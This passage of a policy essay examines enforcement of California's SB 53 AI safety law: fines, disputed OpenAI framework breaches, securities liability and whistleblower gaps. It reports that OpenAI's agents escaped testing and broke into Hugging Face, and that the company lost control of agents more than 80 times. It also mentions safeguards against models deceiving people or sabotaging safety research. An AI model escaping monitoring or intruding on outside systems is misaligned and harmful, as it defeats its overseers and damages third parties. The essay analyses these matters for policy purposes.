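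Even $12 million is small for a company that spends billions on computing. For a developer just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. So the fine alone is unlikely to make a leading developer either keep an expensive promise or withdraw it. An official finding that a developer had lied about safety could do it far more harm by driving away customers and staff and weakening its political support.

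A developer that wants to reduce its legal risk can easily do so by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows if the developer publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training weeks after the law took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing isn't evidence that the law played a part. But if the hydraulic effect occurs in AI, promises that are expensive to keep, like that one, are the first place to look for it.

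### Two alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first public accusation in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk for cyber attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

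OpenAI denied breaking the law and called its own wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, though it admitted it had no definitive test for that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the law's sponsors, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

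If OpenAI's defence succeeds, other developers will learn that an unclear promise is safer than a clear one. A fairer rule would hold a developer to its promise as an ordinary informed reader would understand it, unless the developer had published a clarification before the release. Similarly, courts often interpret unclear insurance policies against the insurer because the insurer wrote them.

The second dispute is about the missing risk tiers. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to the Midas Project, the company's older Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, which is one of the four categories. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and repeated that the older framework remained the basis of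 its safety work.

If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, the case depends on exactly what it had promised to publish. If it never assigned them, the breach looks fairly clear, because the promise specifies an action and the models it applies to. That specificity makes the accusation much easier to test than the February one, and shows why a lawyer might have advised OpenAI to leave the tiers out.

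The state has not publicly accused OpenAI of either breach. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local.

### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and its title page cites those laws rather than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks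 before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

Holtzclaw (2026) reported in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that Bonta wants penalties and a court order making OpenAI change its practices. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI also said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

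Under the older laws, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the break-in met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, and he can use promises OpenAI made anywhere, not only in its framework. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

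Developers may also learn to monitor their systems less closely. The complaint uses OpenAI's admission to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A rival with poorer records might have had nothing to admit. Courts can weaken this incentive by treating a failure to monitor as worse than an honest count of incidents, and by giving credit for prompt disclosure.

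California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His complaint alleges that OpenAI responded mainly with public material and redacted summaries. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood had even less power. Mission Local reported that they could examine only 18 days of activity and had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which an enforcer would need to know.

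Other authorities are also using general consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That suit mostly concerns harm to users, such as addiction and self-harm. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate an inquiry into several developers.

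### Exaggerated AI claims and share offerings

US securities regulators have already punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges. Delphia had falsely said that it used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised over $42 million. They alleged that workers in the Philippines were completing purchases by hand while he told investors that AI did it.

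These cases were easy to frame because each company had made a claim about what its product already did. A case against a developer that claimed to have run a test it never ran would be similar. A case over a promise to keep risks "acceptable" would be harder, because the SEC would first have to establish what the word meant.

A developer takes on more liability when it first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement contains a material error or a misleading omission, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Congress protects some predictions by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings.

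Opinions can also create liability. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a registration statement may still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. If a developer wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate but omitted that its own staff had just broken through them, investors could argue that the statement was misleading.

Under these rules, investors can sue only over facts that matter to them as investors, and they recover losses on their shares, not the cost of a catastrophe. A framework on the developer's website is not automatically part of the registration statement, and a cautious lawyer would keep it out, describe the risks at length and promise very little. A share offering could therefore lead to franker warnings about AI but weaker commitments.

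### Requiring some promises

The state can limit how much developers reduce their promises by requiring every framework to contain certain ones. SB 53 already lists subjects that a framework must address, but a developer can address a subject without committing to anything. A stricter rule could require developers to name the person who can stop a launch, state when they will test each model and specify what happens if a test fails. Developers could still choose many of their own thresholds, since the science of setting them is unsettled. Because they could choose lenient ones, California's recent recommendations would have the state set minimum safety standards.

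How much detail to require is still undecided, and the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists it among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute cites the speed of change as an argument against detailed rules. That is a good reason not to fix a particular biology test in law, but it is a weak argument against requiring a developer to say who makes a decision.

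The First Amendment may also limit what disclosure laws can require. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. A duty to run a test or appoint a responsible officer would probably be safer from such a challenge than a duty to publish an opinion about risk, because it regulates conduct more than speech.

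### Protecting honest estimates

A developer that publishes a 1% estimate of some danger should not have to pay a fine merely because the danger occurs, or it will stop publishing numbers. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects such estimates if they were also reasonable. Courts will need to examine what staff knew at the time, so a developer should record its evidence and any disagreement before it publishes.

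The exemption covers statements but not broken commitments. Under SB 53, a developer that admits it completed evaluations late, as Anthropic did in 2024, could be confessing to a violation, although a court could set a very small penalty. A developer in that position might replace its deadline with "in a timely manner".

Lawmakers could prevent this by waiving the fine for minor breaches that a developer reports and corrects within, say, 30 days. In the worked example, if the waiver cut the average fine from 40 to 10 for a developer willing to report its breaches, the specific promise would again be worth making. The waiver should not cover breaches that endanger people, or repeated breaches, since a developer could otherwise miss every deadline by a week without being fined.

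### Employees who could report a breach

Employees often know about a broken promise long before outsiders do, as Fixler did at DWS. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that they may report substantial dangers to public safety, or violations of the law, within the company, to the attorney general, or to federal regulators. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

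SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff who deal with critical safety incidents, so Winshell described it as an illusion. That is a little harsh, because breaking a published framework violates SB 53, and an engineer on another team who reported it would probably have some protection under California's general whistleblower law.

The larger gap concerns dangers that break no rule. If the developer "may" pause after a failed test under its framework, the engineer cannot report a decision to continue as a violation. Only the covered staff can safely report the danger itself. Promising less therefore protects a developer by making breaches harder to prove and by leaving most of its employees with nothing illegal to report.

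SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States. They found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. A reward under SB 53 would be modest, because even 30% of the maximum fine is only $300,000 per violation. A researcher dismissed by a leading developer could lose more than that in shares.

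The late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protections as well. Some outside testers work under contract and may be the first to notice that a developer has skipped a promised evaluation. California could extend the protection to anyone who learns of a serious danger through work for a developer, whatever their team or type of contract.
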